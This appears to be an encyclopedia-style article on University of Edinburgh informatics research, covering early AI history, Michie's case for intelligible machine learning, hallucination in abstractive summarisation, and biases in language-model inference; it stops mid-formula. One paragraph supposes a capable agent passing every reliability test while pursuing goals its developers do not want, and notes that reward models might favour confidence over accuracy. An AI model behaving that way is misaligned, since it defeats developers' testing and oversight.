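# University of Edinburgh informatics research on trustworthy language models and autonomous systems

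## The School of Informatics and its history in artificial intelligence

The University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics teaches and researches computer science, artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information. The university created the school in 1998 by merging older departments, but AI research in the city goes back to 1963. Only a few places in the world worked on AI in the mid-1960s, including Edinburgh, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024).

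Much of the School's current research is about whether people can rely on AI systems. Some of this work is on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can produce fluent but false text and give inaccurate accounts of a document they have just processed. Other projects involve vehicles, robots and software agents that have to act safely around others.

### Matchboxes, robots and proofs

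Donald Michie, then Reader in Surgical Science, began Edinburgh's artificial intelligence research with a small group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. He had worked with the Bletchley Park codebreakers during the war and had come to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. The group became the Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965. In October 1966 the university formed a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, for which Michie had persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins to come from Cambridge. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the three disagreed about the field's aims from the outset. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would explain human thought.

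Michie built one of his first learning machines, MENACE (the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), from matchboxes because he had no access to a digital computer. Each matchbox represented a position MENACE might face in the game and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random to pick the move. After a win, he added beads of the colours just played, and after a loss he removed beads of those colours. Over many games, the good moves became more likely. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. MENACE's policy was the mix of beads in each box, so anyone could inspect it by opening the boxes and counting the beads.

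The department's best-known machine was Freddy. National Museums Scotland, which owns the last version, dates the first version to 1969–1971 and Freddy II to 1973–1976. Freddy II used a camera and a hand to assemble wooden toy models from a heap of parts, moving the pieces around when one hid another. The team had to build the vision system and the programming environment as well as the robot.

Alongside the robotics work, Bernard Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit studied automated reasoning, meaning programs that prove things. Robert Kowalski, Robert Boyer, J. Strother Moore, Gordon Plotkin, Patrick Hayes and Alan Bundy all worked there. A 1971 paper by Kowalski and Donald Kuehner set out an inference method. A restricted form of it became the basis of Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. Boyer and Moore automated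 inductive proofs about programs. Bundy's team wrote MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems and decided where to search by reasoning about its own reasoning. A proof shows each step that led to its conclusion, so a sceptic can check it, which matters for everything that follows.

### The Lighthill report and after

In 1972 Sir James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, surveyed artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, Edinburgh's main sponsor. The Council published the survey the following year. Lighthill divided the subject into advanced automation (A), computer-based study of the central nervous system (C), and a "bridge activity" (B) that included building robots and was supposed to join the other two. He approved of A and C but thought B, which made up a large part of Edinburgh's work, had no future.

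Accounts differ on why the Council wanted a survey. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the administrative reason that grant applications were increasing. Howe attributes it to quarrels among the senior staff, which the Council had heard about. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, objected that the Council had already endorsed a review by its own computing committee that earmarked machine intelligence for more support, and that the Council's chairman then commissioned Lighthill personally. Michie also complained that Lighthill asked to see Freddy but did not want anyone to run it or explain it to him. Michie's account should be read with caution because he lost the most from the report. He dates the end of the Freddy project to February 1973, which is hard to reconcile with the museum's dates for Freddy II, so some work on the robot probably continued after the decision.

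After the Lighthill report, British academics lost confidence in AI for about a decade, a period known as the "AI winter", and many trained researchers went abroad. The University of Edinburgh held its own inquiry because an earlier reorganisation had failed to settle quarrels among its senior staff. In 1974 it put most of its AI work into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Meltzer and gave Michie a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had four academic staff. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the report and how much to the quarrels, since each contributed to the other.

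Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, the government's response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers, and the academic staff grew from four to fifteen. In 1985 an interdisciplinary group that Longuet-Higgins had founded became the Centre for Cognitive Science, which Williams and colleagues regard as the base of Edinburgh's later strength in language processing. According to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, the School was formed in 1998 by merging the departments of artificial intelligence and computer science, the Centre for Cognitive Science, an institute for applied AI and a research centre on human communication. Michael Fourman led the merger. The new School occupied four sites until the Informatics Forum opened in 2008, and it now has six research institutes, including one for language and one for robotics and perception.

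### Michie's case for machines that people can understand

By the 1980s, as AI succeeded commercially, Michie was worried about programs that made good decisions but could not explain them. The commercial AI of the day was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and applies them to new cases. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) defined an expert system as one that could, among other things, "offer explanations and justifications of its decisions on demand". A program without this ability might still be a valuable product, but he did not consider it an expert system.

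Getting rules out of specialists was difficult because skilled people often cannot say how they do what they do. Michie liked a psychology textbook's example of a typist who can type the alphabet in a few seconds but needs several minutes, and makes mistakes, when filling in the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard. So his laboratory had the computer work out the rules from examples of decisions. The main tool was ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the features of a case with a verdict at the end of each branch.

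Quinlan tried ID3 on a chess ending, king and rook against king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the rook had a move that would let it take the knight or give checkmate whatever the reply. Chess masters can need half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan chose 49 features to describe a position and gave ID3 715 examples. In 34 seconds it produced a tree of 84 tests, which ran five times faster than the best search program he could write. A chess master could make nothing of the tree, which Michie reported was "completely opaque". Michie's group found the same opacity with other chess endings, and industrial colleagues found it in fault-finding for circuit boards.

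Measuring the tree's speed and accuracy would not have revealed this, which makes it a good example. Michie accepted black boxes for some jobs, but not for nuclear power stations or the American system that warns of nuclear attack. He thought that in many areas "control software is already more opaque than is safe", even when people had written it by hand. Cheap automatic programming would add to the problem.

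Michie's remedy was to split a large problem into smaller ones, each with a rule short enough to read. WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had thirty such modules, and its builders derived all of their rules from about 140 examples. He also thought that readable rules had value beyond running on a machine. In a project at the University of Illinois in the 1970s, a plant pathologist dictated rules for diagnosing nineteen soybean diseases, and a program derived its own rules from 307 diagnosed cases. On 376 new cases, the pathologist's rules were right 83 per cent of the time and the program's more than 99 per cent. The pathologist improved his rules to 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the program's as his reference, which he could do only because he could read them.

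*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) was a report for the US Army from the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which Michie had co-founded in 1983. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted knowledge in "forms which are interpretable by both computer systems and human brains", and considered it "dangerous" to automate air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning without such knowledge. They also wanted programs that could "act as tutors to human experts" in subjects too complex for anyone to master alone.

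In a small demonstration in their report, CIGOL, a program by Michie's former doctoral student Stephen Muggleton, received two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. It first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation between the two kings' positions and prompted the user to name it, and the user typed "adjacent". The program had arrived at a concept the user already had, and the user could have rejected it if it had made no sense.

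A second exercise went less well. The project sent thirteen chess experts a perfect 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, taken from a computer's exhaustive table, and asked them to describe its main features. Three replied. One divided the play into phases but then asked, "are they really there?" The human account made the moves easier to follow, but the computer had not used it to find them. Researchers who ask language models to explain their answers face the same doubt about whether the explanation reflects how the answer was produced.

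In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1982) called the range of what people can follow the "human window". Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, trace the idea to biological limits on how much a brain can compute and store. A correct rule can fall outside the window because it is too long to hold in mind or needs too much calculation to apply.

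In 1988 Michie turned the idea into a test, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues restate as three criteria in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner must teach a person what it has learned, and the person must then do better than someone who has only studied the data. Muggleton and colleagues observe that nearly all modern machine learning aims at the weak criterion.

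The third criterion is attractive because it takes the judgement away from the program's developers. Michie did not say how to measure success, but Muggleton's team supplied a measure decades later. People briefly study a learned program, then classify new cases without being able to see it, and their average accuracy is the program's comprehensibility. In the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, the team found that participants could not work out one relation from examples alone, but applied it correctly after seeing the definition that the machine had learned.

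Machine-made explanations do not always help people learn. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai (2020) taught people simple two-player games. Learners given a machine-made theory that fell within human cognitive limits did better than those who taught themselves, but learners given a theory that exceeded those limits did significantly worse. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied the criterion to ordinary-language explanations from then-current language models and concluded that they did not yet suffice for the learning strategy under test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes the same criterion as a central objective for systems that make scientific discoveries, so that people need not take the discoveries on authority.

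Like a good chess teacher's rules of thumb, a machine's lesson can improve someone's performance without describing how the machine reached its own answer. Intelligible explanations can also be wrong. Baskar and colleagues describe a program that explained why a chest X-ray did not show Covid. A radiologist rejected the explanation because it left out a patch of clouding in the right lung. They still count the explanation as intelligible, because the radiologist understood it well enough to reject it.

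### Language models and the groups that study them

Edinburgh researchers were writing programs that produced explanations in English long before language models existed. In the 1970s Anthony Davey wrote a program that played noughts and crosses with its operator and then described the game, including the strategic significance of each move. The program worked from a record of the game. A language model does not work from such a record, and most of its characteristic faults come from this difference.

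A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. During training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the next token better. Information the model memorises in its weights is called parametric knowledge, and information a user supplies with a question is called contextual knowledge. If the weights make last year's mayor the more probable answer but the supplied article names a new one, there is a knowledge conflict, and the basic procedure has no rule for resolving it.

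Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. The weights stay the same between questions, but the activations change with every input. Researchers can therefore record them to see what distinguishes one answer from another, or alter them midway to see how the output changes.

Developers usually train the language model further on human preferences. People compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. MENACE used the same principle, except that the rules of noughts and crosses determine the winner, while the reward model only estimates what people would approve of.

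A hallucination is output that is false or that the text given to the model does not support. A summary can therefore contain a hallucination that happens to be true, if the fact came from the model's memory rather than the article. Faithfulness has two senses. A summary is faithful when its source document supports everything in it, which can be checked against the document. An explanation is faithful when it names what actually caused the system's output, rather than merely sounding convincing. Checking this requires evidence about how the system produced the output, and this was the problem with the chess expert's phases.

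At Edinburgh, Mirella Lapata and Laura Perez-Beltrachini study summarisation and the generation of text from documents and data. Shay Cohen also works on summarisation, and on how programs learn the structure of language. Ivan Titov studies what happens inside language models, and Pasquale Minervini studies how they store knowledge and combine it with information a user supplies. Mark Steedman, who studies grammar, meaning and inference, links the group to its beginnings, having published a computational analysis of Bach with Longuet-Higgins in 1971. Since 2024 the School has hosted a doctoral training centre in responsible and trustworthy natural language processing.

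### Agents and robots

The other strand is research on autonomous systems. The Autonomous Agents Research Group did most of the work on software agents. Stefano Albrecht founded the group at Edinburgh and has since moved it to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where he is now an associate professor. He took his doctorate at Edinburgh, and many of the papers that established the group's reputation date from its years in the School. The group's former Edinburgh page lists its subjects as single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the use of large pretrained models to control autonomous systems. Albrecht also co-wrote a textbook on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which MIT Press published in 2024.

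MENACE's problem becomes much harder with several agents. A matchbox machine can treat its opponent as part of the game, but when agents learn alongside each other, each one's surroundings change as the others learn. One response is goal recognition, inferring another agent's goal from its actions so far, as a driver does when a car slows down and drifts towards the kerb. Another is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with partners it has not trained with or agreed a plan with beforehand.

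Ram Ramamoorthy works on robots that must cope with uncertainty. An undated Robohub profile lists him as director of the School's Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour and lead investigator of a national research project on the governance and regulation of autonomous systems. It also mentions his work at Five, a self-driving company with which Albrecht collaborated as well. Ramamoorthy leads a newer venture, the Centre for AI for Assistive Autonomy, which the University of Edinburgh says aims to make AI tools for autonomous systems that adapt to each user. Robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs, surroundings or partners change, has practical importance there because an assistive robot that copes only with the people in its training data is of little use to anyone else.

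Most of this research is described as work on trustworthiness, which concerns whether people have good grounds for relying on a system in a given job. It is easily confused with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the systems are highly capable. A weak summariser that invents a date is untrustworthy, but it would be odd to call it misaligned, since it may simply be bad at summarising. It is more worrying that a very capable agent might pass every reliability test its developers can devise and still work towards something they do not want. The two problems overlap in preference training. If a reward model scores confident prose above accurate prose, training will have the unintended effect of making the language model more confident whether or not it becomes more accurate.

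## Summaries that add facts: the XSum dataset and its consequences

An extractive summary copies a document's most important sentences, while an abstractive summary uses new ones. By 2018 researchers had several large collections of news articles with summaries, but these favoured copying. News stories put the main points first, so a program that copied an article's first few sentences was hard to beat. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, all then at Edinburgh, set out to build a dataset on which copying would fail.

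Their dataset, XSum (from "extreme summarisation"), pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Many BBC stories of the period began with a one-sentence summary, usually written by the article's author. It had its own label in the web page's code, so a program could extract it and keep the rest of the story as the document. Narayan and colleagues did this for 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017, using 204,045 for training, 11,332 for tuning and 11,334 for testing. The average article has 431 words and the average summary 23.

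Copying sentences from the article did score poorly on XSum. The standard measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Copying the first sentence of an XSum article scored 16 for single words, whereas copying the opening of a Daily Mail article scored 41. Even choosing the best possible sentence by comparing each one with the reference scored only 30, and the team's own neural network reached 32. About 36% of the distinct words in XSum's summaries appear nowhere in the article, compared with 17% in the CNN and Daily Mail collections. The team saw this as evidence of paraphrase and synthesis, and much of it is, but a word can also be new because the summary states something the article does not.

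In an invented example, a journalist opens a story with "A ferry carrying 84 people has run aground off Orkney." The body continues: "The vessel struck rocks shortly after 06:00. Lifeboat crews brought everyone ashore, and two passengers went to hospital. The operator has cancelled sailings until Friday." The journalist doesn't repeat the number of people or the place because readers have just seen them, so once a program removes the opening, the remaining text contains neither.

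Training then adjusts the model's weights to make "84" and "Orkney" more probable after an article that mentions neither. The model cannot learn to find these facts in the article, but it can learn that a summary of a shipping accident gives a number of people and a place. When it summarizes another such article, it will supply a likely number and place.

### What the annotators found

Narayan later moved to Google and helped measure how common such additions were. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 random articles from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, one from the BBC and four from different neural networks. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked every passage in the summary that the article did not support. They were told to ignore the quality of the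 writing.

The annotators also classified the errors as intrinsic, meaning they misuse material in the article, or extrinsic, meaning they add material that is not in it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One network's summary contained an intrinsic error, describing Khan as a "former London mayor". Another's contained an extrinsic error, the name "Nigel Goldsmith", because no Nigel appears in the article.

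| Source of the summary | Any unsupported content | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% |
| Network from the XSum paper | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| Transformer pretrained on other text | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |

A summary counted only if all three annotators had marked the same word, so these figures are probably low. The BBC row matters most because it shows that the journalists' sentences contained unsupported content about as often as the networks' did, as one would expect if the networks had learned to add such content from them. But the dataset does not explain everything, since the networks made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists, and pretraining on other text reduced these errors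 only slightly.

Maynez and colleagues assumed that the BBC's additions were correct and had annotators check the networks' additions against Wikipedia and Google. More than 90% of the networks' extrinsic additions were false. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, so the 90% may include some on which they disagreed.

ROUGE scores had shown little of this. One network generated a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London. It scored 46 for single words, well above the network's average of 30, because it shared words such as "Goldsmith" and "London" with the BBC's reference sentence. ROUGE compares a summary only with the reference, not with the article. Since XSum's references themselves contain unsupported facts, a network can score higher by guessing one correctly.

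The team calculated how well several automatic measures correlated with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the ROUGE scores and 0.43 for an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Using the entailment model to choose among the four networks' summaries raised the faithful share from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered the ROUGE score by 2.5 points. However, a system could easily score well on entailment by copying an article's first sentence, which always follows from the article.

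### Three repairs

Zhao, Cohen and Webber's *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) focuses on numbers, because readers may not notice a wrong figure unless it is wildly wrong. Their Edinburgh system, HERMAN, covers dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals and counts. To train it, they labelled the BBC's own summaries "verified" and made false copies by swapping a quantity for another of the same type from the article, such as one date for another. A neural network learned to tell the two apart and was right about 80% of the time.

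A summariser normally produces several candidate summaries and outputs the one to which it assigns the highest probability. HERMAN instead scores the summariser's candidates and selects the one whose quantities look best supported. With BART, the strongest of the three summarisers in the experiment, this raised the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference summary from 41.5% to 43.5%, but lowered the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary from 49.6% to 47.9%. Choosing the shortest candidate raised the first share further, to 47%, but lowered the second more and left out more quantities.

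The human evidence for HERMAN is weak. Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that were nearly identical except for one quantity. They were unanimous on 19 pairs and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them, a result that chance could easily produce. In one of the other seven, HERMAN had picked a summary that gave a three-year-old girl's age as six. XSum was also poor training data for this task. About 55% of its examples contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries have quantities that also appear in the article. Many of the "verified" labels must therefore have been given to quantities that nobody could verify from the article.

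A different approach is to change what the summariser learns. *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) used an entailment model to filter unfaithful examples out of the training data in many languages. This was Google work, with Lapata as a co-author. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, 2023) kept every example, because discarding some might make the summaries worse, and gave the unfaithful ones less influence. Four of its five authors were at Edinburgh and one was at Cambridge.

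They first needed a way to score faithfulness outside English, where few such measures existed. They ran four English measures over XSum's training examples, two for intrinsic errors and two for extrinsic ones, and averaged the results. They then machine-translated the highest- and lowest-scoring examples into each language and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its score, mFACT, runs from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (faithful) and correlated moderately with human preferences (0.45).

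The score then enters the training rule:

$$\theta^{*} = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z^{(i)} \, \nabla_{\theta} J(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}; \theta)$$

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, α is the size of each step and m is the number of examples in a batch. For each article x and summary y, the gradient of the error J shows how to change the weights to make the model more likely to produce that summary. Ordinary training treats all examples alike, but this version multiplies each example's contribution by its faithfulness score z, so an example that scores 0.1 moves the weights a tenth as far as one that scores 1.

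Qiu and colleagues trained on English and tested on Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. The average mFACT score rose from 33.1% to 34.3%, and ROUGE rose by about half a point. The summaries also contained less copied text, which matters because a summariser can become faithful simply by copying. mFACT rose from 39.6% to 43.2% in Chinese, but it barely changed in Hindi and fell from 38.7% to 36.8% in French. Human judges nevertheless preferred the new summaries in all six languages. They saw only nine articles per language and had only fair agreement, so it is hard to say whether the French summaries improved.

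Their experiments on transfer between languages showed more clearly that ROUGE can improve while faithfulness gets worse. Compared with using 1,000 English examples alone, training the whole model on another language first raised ROUGE from 24 to 32 but lowered one of the faithfulness measures from 84 to 53.

The most ambitious fix makes the model write a plan before the summary. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) used a list of questions and answers as the plan. The paper lists all nine authors, including Lapata, at Google Research, so its link to Edinburgh is through people who had worked on XSum.

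No training data of this kind existed, so the team generated it with a program. For each reference summary, the program wrote many questions, each based on a chosen answer, and discarded any question that led to a different answer. It then divided the summary into short claims, kept at most one question for each claim, and put the questions in the order of the text. For the ferry story, the plan might contain "How many people were on board?" with the answer "84". A model trained on such plans writes the questions and answers first, then the summary.

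In one version, the model plans and writes one sentence at a time. On summaries of television transcripts, an entailment model classified 20.8% of its sentences as following from the transcript, compared with 8.4% for the same network without plans. On two other datasets, the figure rose from 56.1% to 64.4% and from 82.5% to 84.8%. Before the model writes the summary, software can also remove any question from the plan that cannot be answered from the source. In the ferry story, that would remove the detail about the 84 passengers. For the television summaries, this step raised the figure to 24.1%.

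Planning lowered ROUGE on the television summaries from 31.2 to 29.9, and removing unanswerable questions lowered it further to 28.1. Writing a whole plan in advance made the output several times longer, while planning sentence by sentence produced repetitive questions. Human judges considered 82% of the television questions redundant. On one of the other datasets, judges chose the network without plans as best more often than the sentence-by-sentence planner.

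Those judges looked at informativeness, fluency and whether the summary followed its plan, but they did not check the summaries against the source, so the evidence for faithfulness came from the entailment model. A later study, *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (Grenander, Varia and colleagues, 2025), had people evaluate hallucinations. It tested several kinds of plan with small language models on long stories. Grenander was at Edinburgh and most of the co-authors were at Amazon. The summaries often followed their plans well, but the plans contained hallucinations as often as the summaries did, so planning brought no improvement. One possible solution is to take the plan from the source. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) describes two models, one that copies the plan's questions from the input and one that generates them.

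### When the added fact is true

All of these repairs treat an unsupported fact as a fault. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, objected that much of the unsupported content in summaries is true and some of it is useful background. Despite their own results, Maynez and colleagues agreed in principle that additions are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factually correct. They pointed out that a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game.

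Cao and colleagues found much of the added content true, while the Google team found over 90% of it false, probably in part because they counted different units. The Google annotators judged whole summaries, so a single false detail was enough to fail one, whereas Cao and colleagues judged individual names and other entities. Cao and colleagues' detector compares how probable a name is with and without the source document, an approach related to later methods that detect errors from a model's uncertainty.

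The objection also gets stronger as models improve, because a model that has memorised more about the world will more often be right when it adds, for example, that an election took place in 2016. Even in 2020, the pretrained network's extrinsic additions were true about three times as often as those of the network that could copy.

Correctly adding "Orkney" improves a summary for a news reader. The same kind of addition would be a serious mistake in a summary of a witness statement, because the summary should report what the witness said, and including a true fact the witness never mentioned misrepresents the evidence. This also applies to summaries of medical records and of documents that contain errors. Readers also can't tell a correct addition from an invented one without looking it up, which defeats much of the purpose of a summary. So the person who commissions a summary should decide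 whether additions are welcome. If they are, someone has to check them against outside sources, which is more work than checking a summary against one document.

Whether people or language models appear more reliable can depend on how their summaries are checked. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared the two, checking summaries against the source alone and also with outside knowledge. On news stories about scientific papers, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted, but recovered when the check included outside knowledge. The team attributes this to people more often adding context deliberately and models more often making things up. This supports Cao and colleagues' distinction, but false context added by a model is still an error.

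### Faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

The networks in the 2020 study are obsolete. Current language models can write a one-sentence summary on request without special training, so nobody needs XSum for that now. Edinburgh's recent work therefore changes the models' instructions rather than their weights.

In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ask a model to list the important sentences in a long document. They then give it the document and the list in a fresh prompt, and tell it to summarise only what the list contains. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this method raised a sentence-level entailment score on government reports from 48.0 to 65.7. All five authors were at Edinburgh.

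The gain was smaller on a second measure, which breaks the summary into single facts and counts the share that the document supports, as judged by another language model. On the same reports, this share rose from 90.0% to 91.1%, which leaves about one fact in eleven unsupported. The weaker Llama 3.1-8B improved from 78.8% to 83.4%, but the larger Qwen3-32B did not improve. When an old algorithm for picking out central sentences supplied the list instead, Qwen3-8B still achieved more than half of its gain in the entailment score. The method also requires running the model twice, and Qwen3-8B's summaries grew from 491 to 709 tokens.

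The best evidence here on larger models is the study by Liu and colleagues, including Zheng Zhao of Edinburgh, who had led the work on HERMAN. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on Chinese novels, science news, groups of news articles, academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary of 1,820 documents without knowing who or what had written it.

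The raters ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Scoring each quality separately matters here because raters who give only an overall verdict can let fluency outweigh factual errors. The human summaries also scored higher on four automatic checks against outside knowledge, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

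The team commissioned 120 new human summaries to test whether the original ones had put the models at a disadvantage by being unusually good, or helped them by appearing in their training data. With the new summaries, the human lead on faithfulness grew on every dataset. Asking the models to check and revise their drafts reduced the human summaries' win rate on faithfulness only from 68% to 64%. The remaining errors were mostly in claims that required reasoning or synthesis, such as a reversed cause or a changed quantity, and automatic checkers have particular trouble with these. The study describes models from the spring of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

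Language models still add facts when they summarise medical research, where such errors could do harm. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure in all three models. Giving the models related facts from a database of medical research improved the faithfulness score by 0.013. The improvement was statistically significant but probably too small for a patient to notice.

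## Why models affirm what a text does not support, and how such errors are detected

Several repairs for unfaithful summaries use an entailment model to decide whether an article supports a sentence. Large language models can also do this check, and answering from a supplied document requires the same judgment. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) identified two shortcuts that lead models to affirm conclusions a text does not support. Four of the six authors were at Edinburgh.

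The team studied natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. "Google owns YouTube" follows from "Google bought YouTube", but not the other way round, because a company can own something it didn't buy. The team used 1,784 test pairs of this one-way kind, and in half of them the hypothesis followed from the premise. Both statements in a pair contain the same two names, so the answer depends only on the verb phrases. The models were Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, and each prompt included four worked examples.

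### Familiar conclusions and common words

The first shortcut is attestation bias. A model affirms a hypothesis more readily if the statement appeared in its training data, whether or not the premise supports it. The team could not search the training data, so they separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. But this measures which statements a model labels true, and some of these may not have been in its training data. A majority vote of the three models, used instead, gave similar results.

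The second is relative frequency bias, a tendency to affirm when the hypothesis has a more common verb phrase than the premise. This often gives the right answer, because general words are more common than specific ones. For example, sprinting implies running, and "run" is more common than "sprint". The team estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books and left out pairs with roughly equal frequencies, which made up a third of the total.

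A model that affirms a familiar hypothesis may still be right, if the premise happens to support it. To rule this out, the team replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The hypothesis was as familiar as before but no longer followed, so almost any "yes" was an error. (A manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises did imply the hypothesis by accident, which inflates the error rates somewhat.)

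GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed 41.3% of the hypotheses it considered true and 18.8% of the others. Instructing it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these figures only to 39.0% and 17.6%. This suggests that instructions alone may do little to keep a model to what a document supports.

In another control, McKenna and colleagues changed the names, which should make no difference to the logic. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of valid inferences with the original names, but 75.7% with labels such as "location X", 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. They concluded that models use names to retrieve what they have memorised, and that models find it harder to reason about a new statement when its names appeared often in their training data. PaLM did not fully fit this pattern, as it did slightly worse with labels than with common names.

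| | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong affirmations: familiar hypotheses relative to others | 1.9 times | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Wrong affirmations: frequency favours "yes" relative to "no" (names replaced by labels) | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Score when familiarity points to the right answer | 65.5 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Score when familiarity points to the wrong answer | 8.1 | 10.8 | 31.5 |
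| Score when frequency points to the right answer | 42.1 | 53.5 | 63.3 |
| Score when frequency points to the wrong answer | 32.3 | 43.2 | 53.0 |

The scores in the lower rows are for the original pairs, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect performance. An average over all the pairs would hide how badly LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did on those where relying on memory would give the wrong answer. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so their biases cannot have come from instruction or preference training.

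These errors also persisted in later models. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) trained four open models on extra inference examples. LLaMA-3-8B's score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs where relying on word frequency gives the right answer, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs where it gives the wrong one (random guessing would score about 50). Most of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from better use of word frequency as a shortcut. The 70-billion-parameter version hardly changed on either set, and larger models may behave differently.

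*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to exploit attestation bias. The model generates factual variants of the original question, and its answers to them serve as extra evidence.

Attestation bias is a particular problem when models check summaries. If a summary of the ferry story adds "Orkney" and the model learned during training that the ferry ran aground there, it may report that the article supports the addition. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions from a company's staff rulebook. It could give an employee a rule from its training data that the company never adopted.

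### Predicting whether an answer will be right

A chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents normally uses retrieval-augmented question answering, in which software searches the collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The search may return irrelevant or misleading passages, and the model often answers anyway. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, both at Edinburgh, use the passages to predict whether the answer is likely to be wrong.

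They first run the language model on many training questions with one passage at a time, and score how useful each passage was:

$$v = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

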